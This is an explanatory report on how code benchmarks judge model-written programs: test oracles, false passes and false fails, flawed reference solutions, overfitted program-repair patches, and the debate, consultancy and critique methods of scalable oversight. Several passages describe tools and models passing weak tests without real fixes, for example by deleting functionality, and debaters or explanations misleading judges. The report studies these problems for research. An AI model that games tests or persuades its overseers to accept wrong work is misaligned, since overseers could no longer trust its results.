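# Auditing code benchmarks with debate transcripts, and the limits of tests as judges of model-written code

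## What a test suite decides, and how it can be wrong

A code benchmark is a fixed set of programming tasks that researchers use to measure how well a language model writes software. The model writes a program from each task's description, and a script runs the program against tests that the benchmark's makers wrote in advance. The model's score is the share of tasks on which its program passes every test. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, one of the best-known benchmarks, which has 164 hand-written Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. Many newer benchmarks ask for changes to whole code bases rather than single functions, but the scoring rule has hardly changed. *TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 316 new code benchmarks in 2025 and observes that nearly all existing ones still treat a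 task as solved once the submission passes a test suite that has not changed since publication.

A benchmark score measures how often programs pass the tests. It measures how often they are correct only to the extent that the tests match the task's requirements, and those requirements exist in several versions.

### One task in four versions

Suppose someone wants a small function and writes this sentence: "Return the second largest number in a list." What the writer wanted is the task intent. The sentence is the specification, the text from which a programmer or model learns what the code must do. The tests are inputs with their expected outputs, for instance the list [4, 9, 7] with the answer 7. The reference solution is the benchmark's own program for the task. (Where the task is a change to an existing code base, researchers call it the gold patch.) Let the reference here be a line of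 Python that drops repeated numbers, sorts the rest and takes the last but one:

`sorted(set(numbers))[-2]`

A model, given only the sentence, writes something slightly shorter:

`sorted(numbers)[-2]`

Both programs return 7 for [4, 9, 7], but for [5, 5, 3], the reference returns 3 and the model's program returns 5. Both answers are reasonable, just as people will disagree about who came second when two runners tie for first.

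Working programmers write both versions. AtCoder, a Japanese site for programming contests, publishes official solutions to its problems. In en_translator's editorials, the solution to *Second Best* sorts the sequence and takes the second-last value, while the solution to *Next* finds the maximum and then looks for the largest element not equal to it. Sorting is correct for *Second Best* because the problem text, which *IntentCoding* (2026) reproduces from the benchmark LiveCodeBench, includes the condition that all the numbers are distinct. HumanEval's problem 90 reverses the invented task. As *Context-Augmented Code Generation Using Programming Knowledge Graphs* (2024) prints it, the problem asks for the second smallest element of a list, or None "if there is no such element". Its example gives None for [1, 1], which shows that a repeated number counts only once, since the answer would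 otherwise be 1. *The Counterfeit Conundrum* (2024) therefore lists a program that sorts and takes the second element as one that looks right but fails on an edge case.

Half a sentence or one example would have closed the gap in the invented task. It has neither.

### Why benchmarks let the tests decide

The older practice was to compare the text of a model's program with the text of the reference solution. Chen and colleagues rejected this because many different programs do the same thing. For example, a program can find the second largest number by sorting the list or by walking through it once with two variables, and the two versions will share hardly a line. When Chen and colleagues computed BLEU, a standard score of textual similarity, for correct and incorrect programs on sample HumanEval problems, the two sets of scores overlapped heavily. They also noted that developers usually make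 new code pass unit tests before they merge it.

Tests also have practical advantages. They take very little compute to run, and except for the occasional flaky test, they give the same result every time. Persuasive wording doesn't affect that result, so a comment above the function saying "this handles all edge cases" doesn't change what the function returns for [5, 5, 3].

Unlike test suites, models that assess answers by reading them can be misled by explanations. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) gave 14 models wrong answers to assess, with and without a plausible explanation attached. On average, a plain explanation lowered the rate at which they rejected wrong answers by 12.7 percentage points, and an explanation designed to persuade lowered it by 12.5 points. Two models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they saw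 an explanation. The paper tested multimodal questions rather than code, so the size of the effect may not carry over, but the result gives benchmark makers a reason to prefer running a program to reading an argument about it.

The same immunity has a cost. No argument, however good, will make a mistaken test return a different verdict.

### The oracle and its two errors

Software testers have a word for whatever plays this deciding role. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, define a test oracle as a procedure that distinguishes correct from incorrect behaviour of the system under test. In code benchmarks the oracle is usually the test suite. To say what it means for an oracle to err, they imagine a perfect one, the "ground truth" *G*, which always gives the right answer and which, they add, nobody can know except in trivial cases. For an actual oracle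 *D* and a piece of behaviour *a*, they then define two properties:

- *D* is sound if *D*(*a*) ⇒ *G*(*a*): whatever the oracle accepts is correct.
- *D* is complete if *G*(*a*) ⇒ *D*(*a*): whatever is correct, the oracle accepts.

In general, they say, an oracle cannot be both sound and complete. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) swaps the two terms when applying them to specifications, so that a "sound" specification is one that rejects no valid program. To avoid confusion, this report uses "false pass" when the tests accept a program that violates the specification, and "false fail" when they reject a program that meets it. Cem Kaner, who teaches software testing, calls these mistakes the "miss" and the "false alarm" in *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*. He concludes that an oracle that simply tells you whether a program passed is a myth, and that real oracles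 only help you decide. One of his examples is a program that correctly adds 2 and 2 but takes ten hours to do it.

The second-largest task can produce both errors with the same program. Take the sentence as it stands, and suppose its author does not care how repeated numbers count. Either program then meets the specification. But the benchmark's maker runs the reference solution on a few lists, records the outputs, and so writes this test:

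`assert second_largest([5, 5, 3]) == 3`

The model's program returns 5 and fails. The test enforces a reading that the sentence never stated, and the result is a false fail.

Suppose instead that the author adds "Equal numbers count once", and that the suite contains only the lists [4, 9, 7], [1, 2] and [-3, -1, -2]. Every expected value in the suite is right, and the model's program passes all three tests. But it still returns 5 for [5, 5, 3], which is wrong under the new wording. This is a false pass, and it happens because the suite has no list with duplicates. As Lahiri puts it, passing every test guarantees nothing about untested inputs.

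| | Tests accept the program | Tests reject the program |
|---|---|---|
| **Program meets the specification** | Correct pass | False fail: the text allows 5 or 3 for [5, 5, 3], and a test demands 3 |
| **Program violates the specification** | False pass: the text requires 3 for [5, 5, 3], and no test has duplicates | Correct fail |

Both errors come from a specification/test mismatch, where the tests demand, permit or forbid something different from what the specification states. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), an audit of the 89 tasks in the benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0, calls this an "instruction-verification mismatch". Spotting one takes judgement, and the inexpensive models that audited the tasks agreed only moderately on which ones had the defect, with a kappa of 0.60 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect).

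False passes occur in real test suites as well as in invented examples. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) re-examined released sets of deliberately or naturally buggy programs and the tests meant to expose them. Twelve of the 164 buggy HumanEval programs passed, as did 35 of the 40 from QuixBugs, a collection of small classic algorithms with faults. In the part from MBPP, a set of basic Python problems, the test code defined a checking function but never called it, so every program that loaded counted as correct, including 252 buggy ones. Once the researchers called the function, none of the buggy programs passed, and 26 of the 533 supposedly correct entries also failed.

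### What the reference solution adds, and what it smuggles in

It is tempting to let the reference solution arbitrate, since it is a complete program and will give an answer for any input whatever. Yao and colleagues show both the attraction and the danger with a simple piece of set notation. Write *B*(*X*) for the behaviour that *X* pins down, with *T* for the tests, *P* for the prompt (their word for the specification) and *G* for the reference solution, not to be confused with the ground truth above. In a well-formed task, they assume,

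*B*(*T*) ⊆ *B*(*P*) ⊆ *B*(*G*).

The tests check only part of what the text requires, so code can pass them while failing a requirement they don't check, which is a false pass. The reference does everything the text requires, plus some things the text doesn't require. Yao and colleagues call these extras incidental choices. An example is the `set` in the invented reference, which its author may have typed out of habit. Tests built by recording the reference's output may turn those choices into requirements.

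*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) found such choices in a benchmark of biological data analysis. One instruction was to compare gene expression between disease and control samples, but the reference program also adjusted for sex. Another was to correlate gene length with mean expression, but the reference program first filtered the data by expression level. Neither instruction mentioned the extra step, so a model that followed the instructions exactly could well get a different number.

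The nesting is a generous assumption. If the tests check nothing beyond what the text requires, no program that meets the text can fail them, so the formula rules out false fails from the start. In the example where the test requires 3 but the author does not care, *B*(*T*) is not contained in *B*(*P*). The second inclusion can also be false, because reference solutions have bugs. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* confirms a defect in the reference program for HumanEval's problem 141.

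### When nobody has settled the meaning

In the cases so far, whoever wrote the sentence either did not care how duplicates were handled or stated a rule for them. But the writer may have had one answer in mind without making it clear in the sentence. The model's program then belongs in neither row of the table. Running it shows that it returns 5 for [5, 5, 3], but no number of further runs will show whether the writer meant 5.

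*Clarity Is Not Assumed* (2026) calls this semantic ambiguity, where a phrase has several plausible interpretations in its context. Its example, which Lahiri also uses, is the instruction to remove duplicates from a list. Given [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], one programmer keeps a single copy of each number and returns [1, 2, 3, 4], while another removes every number that occurs more than once and returns [1, 3, 4]. Lahiri argues that the user is the only oracle for a specification, and Barr and colleagues likewise rely on a human as a last resort when every automated oracle fails.

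Lahiri describes TiCoder, a system that efficiently asks users what they want their code to do. It generates several candidate programs, looks for inputs on which they disagree, and shows the user a proposed test for such an input. Asked to find the shared elements of two lists, it might propose that [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. If the user answers no, TiCoder discards the programs that keep repeats. In a study with 15 professional developers, participants correctly evaluated 84% of the generated code with TiCoder's help, up from 40% without it.

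So a test can settle what a task means if the programmer sees it before writing the code. The assertion that [5, 5, 3] gives 3 would work well as part of the specification if it appeared in the task description, as the [1, 1] example does in HumanEval. When the assertion is in a hidden suite, the model has to guess the meaning because it can't see the test. Yao and colleagues handle part of this problem by recording a defect in the prompt, rather than a failure by the program, when a behaviour is only implied and the prompt is too vague to require it clearly.

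### Judges, critics, debate and consultancy

A judge is a person or model that decides whether a program is correct by reading it instead of running it, with or without arguments from other people or models. A judge can notice that "second largest" has two meanings, which no test can do, but can also miss a bug that running the program once would expose.

A critic is a model that argues for or against the correctness of another model's answer. A critic is most useful when it gives the judge something to check, such as the input [5, 5, 3] and the value the program returns for it.

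In a debate, models argue about an answer before a judge, who then gives a verdict. The debate transcript contains the code and the arguments. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, by Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, describes two AIs that compete to convince a judge. In earlier work on code, such as the project in *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem*, the experimenters assigned each model an answer to defend. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, let the participants choose their positions. A proposer writes and defends a solution, and a critic agrees or disagrees.

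In consultancy, the comparison format, one model argues for an answer without a critic. In the open form that Elasky and colleagues use, the model argues for its own answer rather than an assigned one. The difference between the judge's accuracy in debate and in consultancy measures what the critic contributed.

To measure accuracy on code, these studies use the benchmark's tests to determine which answers are correct. A wrong endorsement is a judge's or critic's approval of an answer that the benchmark labels incorrect. Elasky and colleagues report the rate of wrong endorsements as the false positive rate. A wrong endorsement differs from a false pass, in which the tests wrongly pass a program, because it shows only that the judge or critic disagreed with the tests, which may themselves be wrong. For example, if the specification allows either 5 or 3 as the second largest number in [5, 5,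 3] but the hidden test requires 3, a judge who accepts 5 is counted as misled.

In a debate over that program, the critic could correctly say that it fails the test, and the proposer could correctly reply that the test requires something the sentence does not. Elasky and colleagues encountered disputes of this kind in the benchmark BigCodeBench and used the transcripts to audit it. They regard tests, judges and critiques as complementary wherever the oracle captures the task's intent imperfectly. But complementary sources of evidence can still contradict one another, and a benchmark has to record one verdict. It therefore needs a reason to let one source decide when the specification, the tests, the reference solution, a judge and a critic disagree about a program.

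## 1982 to 2023: passing tests becomes the measure of correct code

Benchmark makers used tests to decide whether code was correct, a practice they took from software engineering. Software testers had long known that working out what a program should return is harder than running it.

William Howden introduced the term "test oracle" in 1978. *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* (Weyuker, 1982) drew attention to programs whose correct output nobody has a practical way to determine. Many scientific programs are like this, since people write them to compute values they do not already know.

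Barr and colleagues collected 694 publications on the problem, from 1978 to 2012, and sorted them by where the verdict on a program comes from:

- A specified oracle is a formal statement of what the program must do, for instance that the output equals the square of the input (317 publications).
- A derived oracle takes the expected behaviour from something else the tester has, such as the documentation or an earlier version of the program (245).
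- An implicit oracle catches what is wrong in almost any program, such as a crash (76).
- A human oracle is a person who checks the output, and research here tries to make that person's work lighter (56).

By then, researchers had spent nearly four decades on generating test inputs automatically, with much success. Barr and colleagues point out that none of those advances helps check the outputs.

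Two kinds of derived oracle don't need a list of expected outputs. Differential testing runs two programs that should do the same job and flags any input on which their outputs differ, such as [5, 5, 3] for the two programs that find the second largest number. Metamorphic testing changes an input in a way that should change the output predictably. For example, adding 10 to every number in a list should add 10 to its second largest. A 1998 paper, now online as *Metamorphic Testing* (2020), introduced the technique, which builds new tests from ones that a program has already passed and requires knowledge of the problem domain but no oracle.

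Both are partial substitutes. A differential test shows that two programs disagree, but it can't show which one is wrong, or whether the task allows both answers. Both second-largest programs satisfy the metamorphic rule about adding 10. A rule that repeating a number leaves the answer unchanged would distinguish them, but only someone who has already decided that equal numbers count once would think of imposing it.

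### Program repair meets the problem first

Weak oracles were a problem in automated program repair years before language models could write useful code. A repair tool starts from a buggy program and a test suite in which at least one test fails. GenProg, a prominent tool of the early 2010s, used the failing tests to find statements likely to be at fault. It then deleted code at those points or inserted code copied from elsewhere in the same program. It favoured variants that passed more tests and stopped when one passed them all. Its developers reported that it fixed 55 of 105 bugs in C programs.

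In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (2015), Qi, Long and colleagues downloaded the patches from GenProg and two similar tools, applied them and reran the tests. They call a patch plausible if the patched program gives the right output for every input in the test suite, and correct if it removes the defect. A plausible but incorrect patch is a false pass. They analysed every plausible patch in context, and for the incorrect ones they produced a test that exposes the fault.

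| Tool | Patches examined | Plausible | Correct | Defects with a correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 414 | 110 | 5 | 2 of 105 |
| RSRepair | 120 | 44 | 4 | 2 of 24 |
| AE | 54 | 27 | 3 | 3 of 105 |

The drop from 414 to 110 is surprising, because GenProg was supposed to accept only patches that passed the tests. The scripts that ran the tests were faulty. For libtiff, an image library, 73 of the 78 scripts checked only that the program exited with code 0, which normally signals success, and did not check the image. For the language PHP, the scripts ran on the interpreter that GenProg had just patched, so a patch that crashed it could count as a pass.

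The drop from 110 to 5 matters more for code benchmarks, because those 110 patches did produce the right outputs on every test. Qi and colleagues found that 104 of them amounted to deleting functionality. In one libtiff bug, for example, a check against integer overflow sometimes fired when it shouldn't. The test suite included a case where the check fired wrongly but none where it needed to fire, so the program passed every test once the check was removed. Removing it also brought back an old security hole that let a remote attacker run code.

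Qi and colleagues also built Kali, a tool that only removes functionality. Kali found plausible patches for 27 defects and correct patches for 3, while GenProg found plausible patches for 18 and correct patches for 2. They argue that a weak test suite may be enough for human developers, who understand the program and want it to work, but a search procedure has only the tests to guide it. In *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation*, Long and Rinard later found that the candidate patches two newer tools could produce typically included at most one correct patch per defect, and that wrong patches that passed every test were typically orders of magnitude more common.

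Qi and colleagues repaired the scripts, added tests that exposed the bad patches, and reran GenProg on the defects for which it had produced them. It generated 13 new patches for two defects, all of which passed the tests but were wrong. After they added two more tests, it generated none. The stronger suite rejected the wrong patches but didn't help GenProg find correct ones, quite possibly because those lay outside the changes it could make.

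Qi and colleagues concede that the correctness of a patch can be hard to establish, or not even well defined, though they say it was clear for these defects. They read the project histories and found that 36 of the 105 "bugs" were deliberate changes to the program's behaviour. In those cases the old behaviour was not a mistake, and the tests checked for new behaviour that the developers had since chosen.

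In a second study from 2015, *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, Smith, Barr and colleagues evaluated patches with a second set of tests instead of by reading them. They used 998 buggy programs that students had submitted in a first-year C course. Each of the six assignments had two independent test suites, one written by the instructor from the assignment text and one generated mostly by a tool called KLEE to exercise every branch of the instructor's reference solution. The researchers had GenProg and TrpAutoRepair (RSRepair under its earlier name) repair the programs using the instructor's tests, then ran the patched programs on the second suite, which they had held out. They borrowed the term "overfit" from machine learning to describe a patch that passes the tests used to build it but fails some of the held-out tests. For both tools, the median patch passed 75% of the held-out tests.

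One assignment asked for the median of three integers. A student's program passed six of the instructor's seven tests and five of the six generated ones. GenProg, working from the generated tests this time, found a patch that passed all six. One of its changes was to return the third number if the second is smaller than the first. That is correct for (2, 0, 1), the generated test the student's program had failed, but it returns 8 for (6, 2, 8) and 2 for (8, 6, 2), and the median of both is 6. The patched program passed five of the instructor's tests, one fewer than before.

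The generated suite covered every branch of the reference but missed this because so many of its inputs contained repeated numbers. Across the dataset, patches built from generated tests did much worse on the instructor's tests than patches built from the instructor's tests did on the generated ones. Smith and colleagues say that the results may not carry over to large programs, since these are very small ones written by beginners. Still, the results show that a suite can cover a reference solution completely and fail to test a good part of what the assignment asks for.

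One response was to run patched programs on more generated inputs and use an implicit oracle, which counts crashes and memory errors as failures. Yang and colleagues did this in 2017 with a filter called Opad, which removed 321 of 427 overfitted patches. But this method misses a patch that returns the wrong number without crashing or causing a memory error, and they estimated that up to 40% of the generated tests could be more effective with a better oracle.

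### HumanEval and its pass rate

In 2021, Chen and colleagues applied the same acceptance rule to Codex, a GPT language model that they had trained further on public code. Unlike the program-repair tool GenProg, which kept searching until it found a program that passed the tests, Codex wrote its program from the description without seeing them. A wrong program from Codex could still pass if the suite had too few tests to catch the error, but nothing had guided Codex towards errors the tests would miss.

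That difference shrinks when the model gets many attempts. The benchmark's measure is pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* programs for a problem passes. Chen and colleagues estimate it by drawing *n* programs per problem (they used 200), counting the number *c* that pass, and averaging this quantity over all problems:

pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* programs out of *n*, so the fraction is the share of choices that contain no passing program. If two of five programs pass, three of the ten possible pairs contain no passing program, and pass@2 is 0.7. The more obvious formula, 1 − (1 − 0.4)², gives 0.64, but Chen and colleagues show that it is biased.

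Codex solved 28.8% of the problems when it wrote one program for each and 70.2% when it wrote 100. A version with extra training on standalone functions solved 77.5% when the researchers used the tests to choose among 100 programs, and 44.5% when they chose the program to which the model gave the highest average probability. Generating many candidates and using the tests to choose among them looks much like program repair, and it gives wrong programs many more chances to pass.

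### AlphaCode counts the false passes

While building AlphaCode, a system for programming contests, DeepMind's researchers checked by hand how often wrong programs passed the tests. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) reports that they took 50 problems that one of their smaller models had solved according to the tests, and examined one accepted program for each. On HumanEval, 30% of those programs were wrong. On APPS, a larger collection with about 21 tests per problem, 60% were wrong, and on the raw version of CodeContests, their own contest dataset, 62% were wrong.

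These samples are small. The 30% figure represents 15 of 50 programs, and chance alone could move it by about 13 points either way. The rates also depend on how many programs the model generated for each problem. The researchers drew 200 per problem on HumanEval and a million on CodeContests, and they note that fewer attempts tend to produce fewer false passes. The figures therefore do not mean that 30% of all passing HumanEval programs were wrong, though a rate anywhere near that was still high enough to be a concern.

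CodeContests was missing many long test cases because much of it came from Codeforces, a contest site that doesn't display test cases in full when they run beyond about 400 characters. The researchers made new inputs by altering existing ones, for instance by changing integers slightly or swapping characters in strings. To get the expected outputs, they ran 30 correct human submissions on each new input and kept it only if all 30 gave the same output. This is differential testing with 30 programs instead of two. It also drops any input on which correct submissions give different answers, so the tests don't require one of those answers over the others.

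The number of tests per problem in CodeContests rose from about 12 to about 204. The researchers also removed problems that still had too few tests, or whose tests all expected the same output. This cut the share of passing programs that were wrong from 62% to 4%, or two programs in 50, but 46% were still either wrong or too slow. Contest problems state a time limit, so a program that exceeds it also violates the specification, and nearly all the remaining false passes were of this kind. Other researchers later rebuilt the dataset as CodeContests+.

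### EvalPlus multiplies the tests

Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, did something similar for HumanEval with a system called EvalPlus. They describe their study as the first of inadequate tests in such benchmarks, although the AlphaCode team had reported a figure for HumanEval's false passes a year earlier. They added a public replacement test suite and scores for 26 models.

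One of their examples is HumanEval's problem 58, which asks for the common elements of two lists, sorted and without repeats. ChatGPT's program sorted the elements and then removed the repeats by putting them into a Python set, which does not preserve order. The numbers happened to come out sorted on the original test inputs, so the program passed, but it fails when both lists are [6, 8, 1].

EvalPlus finds such inputs in two stages. In the first, it shows ChatGPT the reference solution with a few existing test inputs and asks for difficult new ones, which yields about 30 "seeds" per task. ChatGPT can produce inputs that meet conditions a random generator would nearly always break, such as that a string must be a palindrome, but it is too slow and expensive to produce thousands of them. The second stage therefore alters the seeds mechanically according to their type. It increases or decreases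 a number by 1, removes or repeats part of a string, and inserts, removes or changes items in a list, including nested lists. This stage runs for up to an hour per task, with a target of 1,000 more inputs.

Some of those inputs make no sense for the task. The researchers therefore wrote preconditions by hand, such as `assert n > 0`, for 83 of the 164 tasks, and EvalPlus discards any input that breaks them. It runs the remaining inputs through both the model's program and the reference solution, which serves as the oracle, and compares the outputs. The new benchmark, HumanEval+, averages 764.1 tests per task, against 9.6 in the original by the researchers' count.

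Nearly every score fell. The table shows the percentage pass rates for four of the stronger models, first with a single answer per task generated without randomness, then with randomly sampled answers.

| Model | Single answer: HumanEval | Single answer: HumanEval+ | Sampled: HumanEval | Sampled: HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88.4 | 76.2 | not run | not run |
| Phind-CodeLlama | 71.3 | 67.1 | 71.6 | 67.0 |
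| WizardCoder-CodeLlama | 73.2 | 64.6 | 61.6 | 54.5 |
| ChatGPT | 73.2 | 63.4 | 69.4 | 62.5 |

Liu and colleagues emphasized that two open models, Phind-CodeLlama and WizardCoder-CodeLlama, both beat ChatGPT on the new tests, while neither did on the original ones. This is true for single answers, where WizardCoder's lead on the new tests is two tasks out of 164. It is not true for sampled answers, because Phind was already ahead on the original tests and WizardCoder was behind on both sets. The sampled comparison is also a little uneven, since the researchers used one randomness setting for ChatGPT and chose the best of four for the other models. The general fall in scores is much stronger evidence than the change in ranking.

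The choice of tests mattered more than their number. Liu and colleagues made a small version with about 16 tests per task, chosen so that together they ran the same branches, caught the same artificial bugs and rejected the same wrong programs from other models as the full suite. GPT-4 scored 78.0% on it, close to its 76.2% on the full suite. When they chose tests only to run the same branches, GPT-4 scored 86.0%, and most of the full suite's benefit was lost. As with the students' median programs, how well tests covered the reference solution was a poor guide to how well they caught mistakes.

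### Faulty references and the belief of 2023

When a test suite takes its expected outputs from a reference solution, mistakes in that solution can make the tests wrong. Liu and colleagues wrote their own versions of all 164 HumanEval references, compared them with the originals, and found defects in 18. Ten had faulty logic, five mishandled edge cases such as an empty list, and three were too slow. The reference for problem 124, which checks whether a date is valid, left out a pair of brackets, so Python evaluated its conditions in the wrong order and the function rejected 31 December 1999.

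None of the original tests exposed the mistake, so a model that handled the date properly still passed. If Liu and colleagues had generated their hundreds of new inputs without correcting the reference, any test that included a 31 December would have had the wrong expected answer and failed every program that got it right.

The common view in 2023 was that benchmarks had too few tests and that adding more would fix them. The survey *Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (2023) warned that test suites could be inadequate and lead to false judgements, and presented EvalPlus as a response. The AlphaCode and EvalPlus results show that the view was reasonable for false passes, since every added test is another chance to catch a wrong program.

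But a program must pass every test in the suite, so adding tests can only turn passes into fails. If *A*(*T*) is the set of programs that pass all the tests in *T*, and *T*′ consists of *T* and some new tests, then

*A*(*T*′) ⊆ *A*(*T*).

If the old suite wrongly rejected a program, adding tests can't bring that program into *A*(*T*). Someone has to correct or delete a test.

EvalPlus can't detect ambiguity for a similar reason. If it generated a thousand lists for the second-largest task, using the version that drops repeated numbers as the reference, hundreds of the new tests might repeat the false fail on [5, 5, 3]. The score would fall, just as it does when new tests catch real bugs. GPT-4 passed 20 fewer tasks on HumanEval+ than on HumanEval, but the drop alone doesn't show how many of those 20 programs were wrong and how many followed a different reading of a vague description.

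Liu and colleagues list imprecise task descriptions as a second weakness of existing benchmarks, alongside thin tests, and say that they can make capable models look incapable. Two parts of their work guard against false fails. The preconditions remove inputs outside the task, and the rewritten references remove wrong expected outputs. Both required people to read the tasks one by one, and neither helps with [5, 5, 3], which is a valid input. Meanwhile, SWE-bench adopted the same scoring rule, though its task descriptions are GitHub bug reports and requests that their writers never meant as complete specifications.

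## 2018 to 2024: critics and debates as aids to a judge

While benchmark makers were adding tests, other researchers were asking how people could check answers for which no test exists. They expected AI models to produce work, such as a long proof or a large program, that their supervisors could not assess unaided. Researchers call this problem scalable oversight. One proposed solution is to have models criticise answers for a weaker judge.

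### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a game for two models and a human judge. Both models see a question and state their answers, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements, and the judge decides which model gave more true, useful information. The game is zero-sum, and training rewards each model for winning.

"AI Safety via Debate" (2018) uses the example of a question about where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Each debater picks the point most likely to defeat the other's answer, so the judge doesn't have to compare everything about the two places.

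The proposal depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether this is true in a given setting, but they support it with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are to compute. Suppose the judge can run a quick check *H*. If one model supplies evidence *x*, the judge can settle a question *q* of the form "is there an *x* that passes *H*(*q*, *x*)?" If an opponent may give any reply *y*, the question becomes

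∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*),

or "is there an *x* that survives every reply?" Each further turn adds another layer. With enough turns and perfect play, debate can settle any problem in PSPACE, a very large class that includes perfect play in many board games.

For example, suppose Alice states how many primes there are below a million. The judge can check whether one number is prime but can't check them all, so Alice must also give a count for each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of the two counts is wrong too, and Bob points to it. Alice splits that half in the same way, and after about 20 rounds they disagree about a single number, which the judge checks.

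The claim that a program is correct has a similar structure, since it covers every input and one failing input refutes it. But the theorem assumes a final check *H* that determines whether the program fails on that input, and the invented second-largest task has no such check for [5, 5, 3].

Irving and colleagues present the theorem only as an analogy. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, noted that the original scheme also requires an honest debater who can simulate an exponential number of computing steps. They designed debates in which a polynomial number is enough.

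Language models could not hold such debates in 2018, so the first experiment used images of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that received only six pixels, and it named the right digit 59.4% of the time when those pixels were random. In the debate, two players who could see the whole image took turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. When the liar had to commit to a digit in advance, the honest player won on 88.9% of images, where a win meant beating all nine possible lies. Without that commitment, the honest player won on 74.4%.

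The players could choose misleading pixels, but they couldn't lie about what a pixel showed. In a debate in words, the judge has no guarantee that the debaters' statements are true. Irving and colleagues worried that people might believe whichever debater agreed with them, or might not follow the argument, for instance when the dispute concerned one lemma in a proof of several thousand pages.

### When the judge can't see the text

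By 2024, language models could argue well enough for a proper test of debate. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used multiple-choice questions about science-fiction stories, narrowed to the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one. Each debater could read the story and defended an assigned answer for three rounds before a judge who could not read it. The debaters could quote from the story, and a program marked a quotation as verified if it matched the text exactly.

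In consultancy, the model's assigned answer was wrong half the time, and the judge could ask the model questions. The table shows how often judges chose the correct answer.

| What the judge had | Model judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| The question and the two answers | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

Khan and colleagues also made the debaters more persuasive by generating up to 32 versions of each argument and keeping the one that a model rated most convincing. The judge's accuracy rose with more persuasive debaters and fell with more persuasive consultants. This supports the 2018 claim, since more persuasive arguing helped the debater with the true answer more than the debater with the false one.

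Much of the benefit, however, came from the verified quotations. The model judge was most accurate when it saw only the quotations, less accurate when it saw them with the arguments, and least accurate with the arguments alone. Debate helped largely by giving the judge parts of a text that it didn't have. When the judge already had all the information, Khan and colleagues found no such benefit. With GPT-4 as both debater and judge on ten other benchmarks, debate did worse than the best method without debate on nine. A weaker judge, Claude 2, did not benefit from GPT-4's arguments either.

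A judge of code is usually in this second position. The judge can read both the specification and the program, and the hard part is working out what the program does.

### When the judge can see everything

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a broader comparison with 128 questions from each of nine tasks. Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters and consultants, and four models of varying strength served as judges. In three tasks the debaters had an article that the judge was not given, while in the other six the judge had the same material as the debaters.

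Debate beat consultancy throughout, but Kenton and colleagues concede that a consultant who must defend a wrong answer half the time is easy to beat. A judge who answers the question alone is a harder baseline. When an article was hidden from the judges, debate helped all but the weakest, though all of them did better still when they could read the article. The five text tasks with nothing hidden gave only weak evidence that debate helps. Of the four judges, only GPT-3.5 did better with debate, and its gain was small (*p* = 0.037). Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference, the weakest judge did better alone, and so did Gemini 1.5 Pro when it judged debates between copies of itself.

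The results for debate look better when broken down by the kind of mistake the judge makes. Kenton and colleagues examined the transcripts in which a model defended the answer it would have chosen itself. In consultancy, the judge agreed with the model about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. In debate, judges accepted right answers a little less often but caught wrong ones much more often. This trade is useful if the judge's verdicts are used to train the model, because each endorsement of a wrong answer rewards a mistake.

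One of the five text tasks involved code, but it was a narrow test of programming. It used GSM8K, a collection of 8,500 school-level arithmetic word problems. For each problem, Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote 32 short Python programs, and the researchers ran them all. They then asked the judge to choose between one program whose output matched GSM8K's answer, which counted as correct, and one whose output didn't.

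A program therefore counted as correct if the single number it produced matched GSM8K's answer. A program that reached the right number by faulty reasoning was a false pass, and a sound program was a false fail if GSM8K's answer was wrong. The judge also did not need to consider other inputs, which is where people usually look for bugs.

Kenton and colleagues then read 24 debates in which their strongest judge had chosen the wrong answer. Twelve came from a logic task, and the judge had made a logical error in 11 of them, often after the losing debater had correctly pointed out the flaw. The other 12 came from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Six of those questions were ambiguous, and the debater with the supposedly wrong answer had won by finding a reading that supported it. These six counted as judge errors in the scoring, but they could equally be counted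 as defects in the questions.

### Critics that help people find flaws

A critique is one step in a debate, and it is easier to study than a whole debate. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models at OpenAI to point out flaws in summaries. They then asked people to list every flaw they could find in a summary, and gave some of them eight critiques from a model to accept, edit or ignore. The people given critiques found about 50% more flaws.

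Some of those flaws might not have been real. To check, the researchers had people write misleading summaries and record the flaw they had hidden. Reviewers found the hidden flaw 45% of the time with the model's help and 27% without it. The summary writers also rated the reviewers' critiques, and judged 71% of those written with help to be valid, compared with 73% of those written without it. So the extra critiques were about as reliable as the rest, at least after a person had chosen which ones to keep.

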